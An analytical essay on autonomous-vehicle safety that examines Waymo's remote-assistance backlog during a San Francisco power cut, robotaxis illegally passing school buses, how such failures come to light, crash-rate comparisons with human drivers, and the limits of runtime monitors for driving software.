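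Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from an agent that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

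Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to "markedly exceed" the usual volume. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but that is the number of stops, about two per car on average.

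Waymo points out that some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals, which is a reasonable objection to using the total to measure the backlog. But Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, how long the answers took, or how many of the stops were waits for an agent, so outsiders cannot calculate a better measure.

Staffing figures from February 2026 suggest that Waymo's agents have little time to spare. Spread evenly over the week, the company's 400,000 trips come to about 34 an hour for each of the roughly 70 agents on duty, or one every 106 seconds. If every trip produced one question, the agents could probably cope. With five questions a trip, they would have about 21 seconds for each. They would have even less time at busy hours, and some of the 70 handle collisions and talk to the police instead of answering questions.

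A power cut makes this much worse because hundreds of cars need help at once. If, for illustration, 70 agents served only the 829 cars in San Francisco and spent 20 seconds on each question, they could answer 210 questions a minute. They would keep up if each car drove for five minutes between questions, because the cars would send at most 166 a minute. If each car drove for only two minutes, the cars could send about 415 a minute, and a queue would grow until each car's cycle of driving and waiting lasted about 3.9 minutes (829 ÷ 210). Each car would then wait nearly two minutes for every answer.

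The real agents also served other cities, and the 829 cars were not all on the road at once. But the example shows why response times can stay normal for hours and then rise quickly, because the wait grows only after requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. KQED notes that from July 2026, a state law required companies to connect emergency crews with a human operator within 30 seconds. That limit applies to phone calls from the crews, not to requests from the cars.

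Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He is right that Waymo could have reduced service sooner, since it took almost an hour after the surge began to suspend rides. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary, which limits the number of questions before the queue grows too long.

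The software also contributed, because it left cars standing in traffic until someone replied. More staff might not have cleared every blockage, either. Stanford CIS observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent deals with one car at a time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

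At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could add agents to match demand. His colleague Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

Waymo can now also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context so that they ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Asking less often about dark signals seems sensible, given how many the cars crossed that day. But it could also remove a useful check if agents' answers had often stopped cars from making mistakes, and Waymo has not disclosed how often they did.

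## Who noticed the failures, and what the counts show

Waymo logs every exchange between its cars and its remote agents, so it can count help requests exactly. That count excludes failures the cars did not detect, because a car that detects no problem does not request help.

The number of help requests can be misleading. Suppose one fleet sends 100 requests in a week and makes 10 silent errors, while another sends 50 requests and makes 30. Someone with only the request logs would prefer the second fleet. A fall in requests over time is also ambiguous, because the software may have learned to handle more scenes or may have become more confident about scenes it misreads.

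The log is useful only after somebody has found an error in another way. An investigator can then check what the car sent just before the error. NTSB had both video of the January 2026 pass in Austin and the text of the car's question.

### How the cases came to light

Cameras on school buses caught most of the publicly known passes. Austin ISD installed them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, Ekbatani reports. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* says the system automatically sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff send the district's police only the clips that seem to show real offences. The police review those clips and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a Waymo car is Waymo.

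Bus cameras in Austin can lead to a police citation even when there is no crash, witness or person in the driver's seat. But the cameras and the citations are largely a single source of reports, because the citations start with the cameras. If a camera misses an illegal pass, no citation follows unless somebody else reports it.

Other cities may have far less camera coverage. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents around its buses, but it is unclear whether those buses carry cameras. Koopman expects many more passes happened in places where buses have no cameras. He is probably right that there were some, though nobody outside Waymo can say how many.

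The Atlanta case came to light when the local station WXIA-TV aired a bystander's video in September 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days after the incident. The agency attributes the investigation to media reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), where the table of known incidents lists one media report and none from the manufacturer.

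The federal order on crash reporting covers crashes, and the car in Atlanta hit nothing, so that count of zero doesn't show that Waymo withheld a required report. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the crash report prompted an investigation within five days, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

Waymo's field monitoring was the first to find at least one event, the earliest in its recall filing with NHTSA. That event drew no citation, so an operator can evidently find errors that the police never hear about. Koopman argues that Waymo should have known about the passes before the Atlanta video and that it acted only under public pressure. Waymo's engineers found the defect after the broadcast, which fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because they found it through the company's own figures.

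Passengers had little chance to report anything, because the cars in the Cruise, towed pickup, pole and flood cases were empty, as was the car that requested help with the bus in Austin. A passenger looking at a phone may also not notice a stop arm.

| Case | First to notice, as far as the public record shows |
|---|---|
| First known event from the school bus defect, September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring |
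| Atlanta school bus, September 2025 | A bystander with a camera |
| Austin school buses | Cameras on the buses |
| Cruise pullover, 2023 | Probably a remote operator watching live, after an automatic crash notice |
| Phoenix utility pole, 2024 | The waiting customer heard the crash; how Waymo learned of it is unclear |
| Towed pickup, chains and gates, flood water | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Unclear, though Waymo began a review the day after five of the events |

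The public knows the details of many chain and gate collisions because companies had to report them to NHTSA. Companies may now report fewer of them, because a change to the federal order that took effect in 2025 raised the damage threshold. Before the change, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that car insurers fund.) A collision with a chain at 3 mph may now be missing from public records, though some light contacts will still qualify because a robotaxi's sensors are expensive to replace.

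### What NHTSA asked Waymo to supply

A list of known passes cannot show how many were silent or how often they happen. NHTSA asked for most of the missing information in its letter of 3 December 2025, which covers incidents from the previous three years. The table lists the main items it requested and what has since become public.

| NHTSA asked for | What it would help to establish | What is public |
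|---|---|---|
| The time at which the system requested remote help | Whether the failure was silent | The order of events in one later pass, on 12 January 2026 |
| Whether the car detected a potential or actual collision | Whether a contact with staff was a crash alert | Waymo's statement that the recalled defect caused no collisions |
| How many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus | The rate of passes per encounter | Waymo's figure of "thousands" of encounters a week |
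| How Waymo first learned of each incident | Which channel found it | Field monitoring, for one event |
| The software version at the time | Whether the car already had a fix | The dates of the roll-out |
| Separate totals for complaints, field reports and citations | How much each channel contributes | 12 citations that Waymo connects with the defect |

The first item matters most for failures that never triggered a request for help. An investigator who knew the times of any request and of the pass could tell whether the car never requested help, requested it too late, or received a bad answer.

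Even complete answers to the questions about individual incidents would cover only those Waymo already knew of. The count of encounters is broader, but it could also miss some. Waymo would presumably produce it by searching its driving data for stopped school buses. If the search relies on what each car recognized at the time, it will leave out every bus that the software mistook for something else, and those are the encounters in which the car is most likely to pass the bus without requesting help. Waymo could avoid this by having people or newer software check the recordings, but it is not known whether it did.

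Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer, and a company that fails to respond fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. So NHTSA probably has much of this information, but no reply appears to be public. Even a public copy might reveal little. Waymo's reply in the Santa Monica investigation reprints NHTSA's questions, which are nearly the same, but the spaces for the answers are blank, apparently because of redaction. NHTSA had by then added two questions, about where the remote staff were and how long the signal took to reach them.

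In the later recall query, NHTSA also marked the number of incidents from the manufacturer as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Estimating the errors nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete lists of events can sometimes give an estimate of how many events are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

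Suppose that bus cameras find 20 passes in a city, the company's logs find 15, and 10 passes are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The logs contain 10 of the cameras' 20 passes, or half. If the logs also caught half of all the passes, and they caught 15, the total must be 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 different passes (20 + 15 − 10), so about five went unrecorded. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An overlap of 8 would have raised the estimated total to 37.5, and an overlap of 12 would have lowered it to 25.

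The method assumes that the two sources find events independently, so that a pass on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is doubtful for robotaxis. A car that drives past a bus in daylight while children are crossing is conspicuous both on camera and to anyone reviewing the company's data, but both sources may miss a car that creeps past just before the stop arm folds in. The next table shows a city with 60 passes, of which 20 are conspicuous.

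| | Conspicuous passes | Inconspicuous passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cameras find | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Logs find | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Both find | about 10 | about 0 | about 10 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 30, half the true number. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the conspicuous passes, which makes the logs appear to catch half of all passes when they catch only a quarter.

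The same thing happens if one list helps to create the other. When a citation arrives from Austin, Waymo can look up the car's data and add the pass to its own records. The overlap then grows and the estimate falls. A fair estimate would count only the passes that Waymo found by itself, which is one reason NHTSA's question about how the company first learned of each incident is useful.

The estimate can also be too high. If the cameras cover mostly suburban routes and the company reviews mostly downtown trips, the lists will hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. Outsiders cannot yet make such an estimate for the real passes, because Waymo has not published a list of those it found.

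### Crash rates against human drivers

The known failures are few compared with the distance Waymo's cars drive. The 16 collisions with chains and gates happened over two years, when the cars covered most of their first 50 million driverless miles. Comparisons with human drivers are the best evidence of whether such a record is good or bad.

The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal seems to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers. They compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to figures quoted on the website Human Progress, injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower, crashes with pedestrians were 92% lower, and single-vehicle crashes were 93% lower.

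IIHS published a more independent comparison in July 2026, though its announcement does not mention peer review. It counted only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the rate of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

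The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Across all companies, they considered only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough to be reported. If that threshold is too high, Waymo looks better than it should. However, their injury figure is close to Waymo's own, and insurance data also favor Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Waymo has less control over that count because the other party usually makes the claim.

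More recent figures come only from Waymo. On its safety page, Waymo claims its cars have had 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. This implies about three crashes instead of an expected 50. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about silent failures, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate or lead to an insurance claim. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, which would include hitting a pole, but its filter probably removed most of the minor collisions with chains. Waymo compares crashes only on surface streets, so its figures exclude incidents in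 freeway construction zones.

IIHS's data and the peer-reviewed paper also predate the August 2025 release that worsened the school bus problem. Koopman objects that most of Waymo's miles were driven on older software and may not predict how the current version behaves. That objection is fair for a new defect in one kind of scene, but weaker for the overall crash rate, which has stayed low in Waymo's figures through many releases.

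Other companies provide even less data. Federal rules do not require them to report their mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which reports its mileage voluntarily. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types without mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. But they cannot tell from the mix whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

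### Waymo's claim about school buses

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In January 2026, he repeated the claim and praised Austin ISD for reducing violations by human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

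To support that claim, Waymo would need to know how often its cars and human drivers illegally pass a stopped bus per encounter. It has published neither rate, though its Safety Board reviewed information about human passing rates before deciding on the recall. The best-known national number, an estimated 42 million violations a year, comes from surveys and doesn't include how many times drivers met a stopped bus and waited.

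Koopman argues the opposite by counting violations per car. Austin ISD recorded 24 violations by a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates that human drivers commit about 1 for every 100 cars, based on about 7,000 violations and the number of cars in the area.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles driving a total of two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per vehicle. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 miles a week. Per mile, Koopman's twelvefold gap shrinks to roughly threefold. But miles are an imperfect substitute for encounters with school buses, since many people commute just when the buses are running, while robotaxis also work at midday and late at night. And if the 7,000 human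 violations cover a full year, as Ekbatani's account suggests, the gap widens again, because Waymo's 24 occurred over about five months.

Koopman also cites the district's police, who say that about 98% of drivers with a violation in the first semester did not get a second. He concludes that people are more trainable than the robotaxis. But if only about 1% of cars get a violation, hardly any would get a second even if no driver learned anything. The drop in Austin's yearly total, from at least 10,000 before the cameras to a little over 7,000, is better evidence that fines work.

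Waymo's claim could be true, but the public evidence does not support it, and the per-car figures are some evidence against it. Koopman would not accept even a favourable average, because he argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. On that view, a low crash rate at intersections cannot make up for passing stopped school buses. The standard may be too strict for rare and confusing scenes, where careful people also fail, but it seems reasonable for a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, where the driver only has to wait.

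## Why a car's own checks can miss its errors

A runtime monitor checks a robotaxi's driving software as the car drives. Its main limitation is that it has no correct answer to compare the software's output with. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that many conventional monitors can read a system's true state and compare it with a rule, but nothing on a car can confirm whether an object really exists. A robotaxi's monitor therefore has to look for signs that tend to accompany errors.

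### How a signal becomes an alarm

A typical monitor computes a score from some measurement several times a second and compares the score with a threshold. Some designs wait until the score stays past the threshold for several updates, so that a brief crossing does not stop the car. A more sensitive threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct driving.

The table applies four common signals to the earlier cases. No company has published the scores its software produced, so the last two columns are inferences from the accounts of what happened.

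| Signal | What raises the alarm | Might have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The score for a label or a plan falls below a limit | Flood water that the software rated only "potentially" impassable | Closed ramps, if the software never detected the signs and so had no score for them |
| Disagreement | Two models, or two parts of the software, give different answers | The Cruise crash, with an obstacle in front and a recorded impact at the side | A chain that every model dismissed as noise |
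| Unusual input | The scene differs too much from the training data | The pickup towed backwards at an angle | Stopped school buses |
| Lack of progress | The car covers too little ground in a set time | A car already stuck in flood water | School bus passes, closed freeway lanes and the Cruise pullover |

The school bus cases are especially hard to catch with these signals. Waymo's cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week, so a stopped school bus is not an unusual input. In the events behind the recall, the cars had already begun to yield, so the software had probably identified the bus with high confidence. A check for lack of progress would be more likely to raise an alarm while the car was correctly waiting than when it moved off.

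### The silent failure rate

The basic relation is simple:

silent failure rate = error rate × chance that an error raises no alarm

In an invented example, a fleet has a million encounters of some kind and makes 100 errors. The monitor flags 90% of the errors in time for a help request, which leaves 10 silent failures. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 encounters that the cars handle correctly, which produces about 10,000 needless requests. About one request in 112 concerns a real error.

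*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls the danger a monitor removes its "safety gain", the danger that remains the "residual hazard", and the lost performance the "availability cost". To cut the needless requests to about 100, the fleet would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and the monitor would probably miss more errors with a threshold that strict.

The 90% figure assumes that the monitor has a fair chance of catching any error. Suppose that the monitor shares the mistake behind half of the 100 errors, perhaps because it uses the same wrong label. It flags none of those 50 and still flags 90% of the other 50. Silent failures rise to 55, but the number of needless requests hardly changes, so the problem would not show up in the request log.

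A monitor can miss a larger share of errors as the driving software improves, so multiplying its old miss rate by a new release's error rate can be misleading. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive a simulated car, and paired each with the same monitor, which used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. In the lightest traffic, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the last crashed 0.29 times. But the monitor prevented 76% of the first version's crashes and only 57% of the last version's, because the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing.

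In one setting with more vehicles, the last version crashed 26% less often than the second version when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is, and their simulated cars were far worse than any robotaxi. Even so, a company that has measured its monitor on one release cannot assume the figure holds for the next.

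### Overconfidence

The driving software produces its own confidence scores. If the scores are well calibrated, labels with a score of 99% are wrong one time in a hundred. Overconfident software is wrong more often than its scores imply, and a monitor that flags only low scores will miss errors with high scores.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to hold a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In 100 normal runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. With so few runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), which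 would mean 36,000 false alarms in a million normal runs.

In one run, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor flagged this because someone it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area. A similar rule might have helped in the Cruise crash, where the software lost track of a woman a few metres ahead.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule, under which a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". But a car could not use this rule to raise an alarm on the road, because checking it requires knowing what the object really is. Engineers could only apply it afterwards, to recordings that people have labelled. The 94% detection rate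 also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang counted failures against the same requirement they had built into the monitor.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes two tests in which an uncertainty-based monitor failed to prevent a collision. In one, animals crossed the road and the monitor never triggered. In the other, a warning appeared when a pedestrian was in the lane, but it did not last for the three consecutive updates the monitor required, and the car hit the pedestrian. The paper uses these examples to promote its own design, which checks the planned path instead, so they don't show how often uncertainty-based monitors fail.

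A monitor that reads only the software's labels also can't distinguish some errors from correct labels. Suppose the software labels a school bus with its stop arm out as a parked bus with no signals. The monitor receives the same data as it would for a bus that really is parked with no signals, so it must flag both or neither. If it flags both, the car will ask for help at every parked bus. A monitor that examines the camera images itself could in principle tell the two buses apart.

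### Shared causes

Several models can check one another, with any disagreement raising an alarm. This works only if they make different mistakes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often that happens, using images from a driving simulator. They also derived limits on what voting between models can achieve:

share that all models get right ≤ reliability of the combined system ≤ share that at least one model gets right

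The upper limit holds because voting cannot recover an object that every model missed. The lower limit assumes that the system never discards a detection that all the models got right. Nagao and Machida's result is about voting, but the upper limit also matters for alarms that rely on disagreement between models, since models that all miss the same object do not disagree about it.

The first model was correct on 80.6% of objects. At least one of five different models was correct on 95.6%, so all five were wrong together on 4.4%. If each had been wrong as often as the first and their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together on only about 0.03%. This comparison is rough because the models differed in accuracy, but the observed rate is more than a hundred times higher. Similar models shared more errors. Two from the same family were both wrong about 16% of the time,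 compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs.

Adding models also made disagreement more common. All five were right in only 62.8% of cases, and in about a third, some were right and others wrong. A monitor that flagged every such disagreement would raise too many alarms to be useful on a busy street.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. Language models are very different from driving software, so this is only weak evidence. But if the same pattern held for cars, more accurate models would be less likely to set off a disagreement alarm when both were wrong.

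Even very different models can fail together if they receive the same bad data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of camera frames that freeze or arrive late before the software combines them with data from other sensors. A calibration error can also shift where the car places objects, even though each sensor appears to work normally. Map errors can cause shared failures too. The Cruise car's map had a wrong lane edge, and a second planner using the same map might well have also directed the car to pull over.

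Researchers have also derived limits on how many faults a system can diagnose. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory about computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) develops the idea and defines a system as κ-diagnosable if its checks can correctly identify every active fault when there are at most κ. The value of κ depends on the system's redundancy.

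A car might compare three detectors that should give the same answer. If one is wrong, it can be identified because it disagrees with the other two. If two are wrong in the same way, the comparison wrongly singles out the working one. The formal results assume that a given set of faults determines the outcome of each check, whereas comparisons on a real car are noisy. They also concern identifying the faulty part, which a car needs to do if it is going to drive on, but not if it is going to stop.

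### Wrong priorities

A car can perceive a scene perfectly and still act wrongly because it was designed with the wrong priorities. Measuring its uncertainty about what it perceives won't reveal this fault, and a monitor that checks its plan against the same priorities will also miss it.

The school bus defect was partly of this kind. A monitor that checked the car's predictions might have caught the false conclusion that the car was in the way, but not the rule that gave moving aside priority over waiting for the bus.

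Recent simulations suggest that, at least in research systems, collisions often involve a road user the software had already detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined DiffusionDrive, a model that turns sensor data directly into a driving path. In 95.9% of its collisions, the model had detected the other road user beforehand, meaning it had found them at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. When the threshold was raised to 70%, the share was still 89.3%. A second model, SparseDrive, gave similar results.

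The test scenes were deliberately dangerous, and a car may hit something it has detected because it misjudged a path, even if its priorities were sound. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about Waymo's cars, but they show that a monitor could judge perception perfectly and still miss most of the collisions in such a test.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) kept the perception of another research model, UniAD, and replaced its planner with 16 textbook ones. Nine of them drove better than the original. In one scene, UniAD's own planner kept going and hit a car that the software had detected, while the best textbook planner passed it on the left. The car was really there, so more doubt about the detection would have been misplaced, and the system needed a better planner.

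### Detection rates and false alarms

Some newer monitors use data from the whole driving system. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one on the messages that pass between perception, prediction, planning and control. It estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds, and can detect conflicts between modules that each look normal on their own. They tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

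With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, the monitor flagged 49% of the frames before a highway crash and 65% of those before an intersection crash. With a 1% target, it flagged about 25% in both settings. At the 5% target, a detector of unusual signals flagged only 11% and 23%, respectively.

The results look better per run, because a monitor needs only one alarm before each crash. At the 5% target, the monitor caught all 25 highway crashes. But the published precision figures imply that it also raised at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended safely, and that the detector of unusual signals did so in all 50. The software produced 20 frames a second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame averages one false alarm a second, though probably in clusters. These runs were unusually risky, so ordinary streets might trigger fewer alarms.

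The table collects results from several designs. They are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different tasks and counted false alarms differently.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for pedestrian detection (Yang and Wang) | 29 of 31 | None in 100 normal runs |
| Lidar with emergency braking (Terrosi and colleagues) | 54% to 76% of crashes | 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps |
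| Crash prediction on a highway, 5% target (Cheng and colleagues) | 25 of 25 crashes | 42 of 50 safe runs |
| Crash prediction at an intersection, 1% target (Cheng and colleagues) | 64 of 99 crashes | 4 of 33 safe runs |

In Cheng and colleagues' tests at the 5% target, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before a highway crash and 2.8 seconds before an intersection crash. That is enough time to brake but probably not to get an answer from a remote agent. Their monitor also predicts only collisions. The monitor's training data counts a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone as driving safely, so even a perfect version would raise no alarm.

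More specialized monitors fit some of the other cases better. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a test that accumulates evidence across video frames and declares that a track has failed once the evidence is strong enough. Across two tracking programs and four sets of video, most alarms came soon after the failure. According to Koopman's timeline, the Cruise software first lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before the impact and nearly four seconds before the pullover. An alarm might therefore have come in time to prevent the pullover, if the software had a rule to stay still after losing track of a person.

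A monitor of the software's motion predictions would be more relevant to the towed pickup. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests how quickly such a monitor detects that conditions have changed. It took 8.2 time steps on average when the researchers specified in advance what the change would look like, and 12.4 when they did not. Without that information, its score for telling altered scenes from normal ones also fell from 0.95 to 0.895, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pickup fits the second case, since nobody at Waymo seems to have expected it.

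The best recent figures on progress checks come from robot arms. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor that counted the steps since an arm last made progress caught 87.9% of one system's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and the researchers calculated that acting on the alarms would be worthwhile only if that rate were below 1.01%. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), only 12% to 30% of failures involved an arm that was stuck or making no progress. Other failures included reaching for the wrong object, which is more like a car driving past a school bus. A failed task eventually stops progressing whatever the cause, which may explain why the monitor in *RESCUE* caught so many failures but caught them late.

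*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three kinds of monitors on images for landing aircraft: one for operating conditions, one for unusual images, and one for the limits of the model. Combining them improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, but each added monitor further reduced availability.

An alarm also has to lead to a useful response. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when a car can no longer complete its trip as planned. Late or missing detection contributed to 9 of 30 unsuccessful runs. The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to a backup controller that could not recover in dense traffic or on a constrained route.

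### The case for ordinary software defects

There is a strong argument that these failures reflect ordinary software defects more than any weakness in how the cars judge their own uncertainty. Each recall describes a specific fault, such as a wrong score, a missing map edge or a bad ranking. Engineers found the fault and sent a correction to every affected car, usually within weeks or months.

| Waymo defect | First known event | Fix on every affected car | Time between |
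|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 days |
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 days |
| School bus priority | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
| Chains and gates | December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | About two years |
| Flood water | 20 April 2026 | Final remedy unfinished when Waymo filed the recall on 6 May | Unknown |

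In the invented example with 55 silent failures, a monitor that caught every error it did not share with the driving system would prevent only five more failures. Correcting the shared mistake would prevent the other 50 without any extra help requests. Better driving also helps when there is no time to ask for help.

In the Santa Monica crash, for example, Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Blad. The second figure comes from Waymo's own model, which assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph near a school with children about. But if the model is even roughly right, the car's fast braking reduced the harm.

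The evidence supports the argument best for the utility pole, where Waymo corrected the score and the map in just over two weeks, and less well for the school buses. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo maintained its November update had "meaningfully improved" performance. But Atlanta's count of illegal passes rose from six in November 2025 to nine by late January, according to Blad, and NHTSA was still examining whether the fix was adequate a year after the roll-out.

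The times in the table also start with the first event that Waymo knew about or later identified. Engineers can't correct a defect until someone notices its effects, which may take much longer. Once they have identified a defect, fixing the driving should take priority over improving the car's ability to detect its own errors. A monitor is most valuable before then, when a new release has introduced an error that nobody has found, but it will catch the error only if it doesn't depend on the same mistake.

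## Safeguards that do not depend on the car noticing

A monitor that relies on the driving software's labels can repeat the software's mistakes. Other safeguards use simpler triggers, such as a bump, a place on a map, the time of day, or a report from a witness. They are not fully independent of the car, since a sensor still has to register a bump. But the Cruise car in 2023 correctly detected a collision and then misjudged the point of impact, so contact alone would have been a safer trigger than the software's interpretation of it.

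### Staying still after contact

One safeguard is a rule that a car that hits anything must stop and stay where it is until a person has checked the area around it and released it. The software no longer chooses between staying and pulling over, so if it misclassifies the impact, the car still won't move.

Koopman proposed such a rule after the Cruise crash. He also sets a stricter condition, that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, should be unambiguous before the car moves. A remote operator could perhaps have met that condition in that crash, because one camera showed the woman's legs throughout. If a person were completely under a car, the cameras might not show them, and someone would have to go and look, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

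The rule does not prevent the first impact. It also fails if the contact is too light to detect, if the operator releases the car by mistake, or if losing the connection allows the car to move.

The main objection is that a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. Cruise's pullover rule and Waymo's tool for moving stopped cars suggest that operators take this danger seriously. The danger depends on the traffic and the length of the wait. For illustration, if a freeway lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about four reach the stopped car during a ten-second wait and 125 during a five-minute one. On a city lane with 300 vehicles an hour, the figures are about one and 25.

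Koopman replies that safety justifies a brief wait regardless of public pressure to keep the roads clear. This is convincing for a street like the one in the Cruise crash, where the speed limit was 25 mph, but less so for a freeway, where pedestrians are rare and the drivers behind may arrive at 65 mph. A company could set a shorter wait on freeways, but the exception should depend on the type of road and not on how the software classifies what the car hit, because a wrong classification could set the car moving again.

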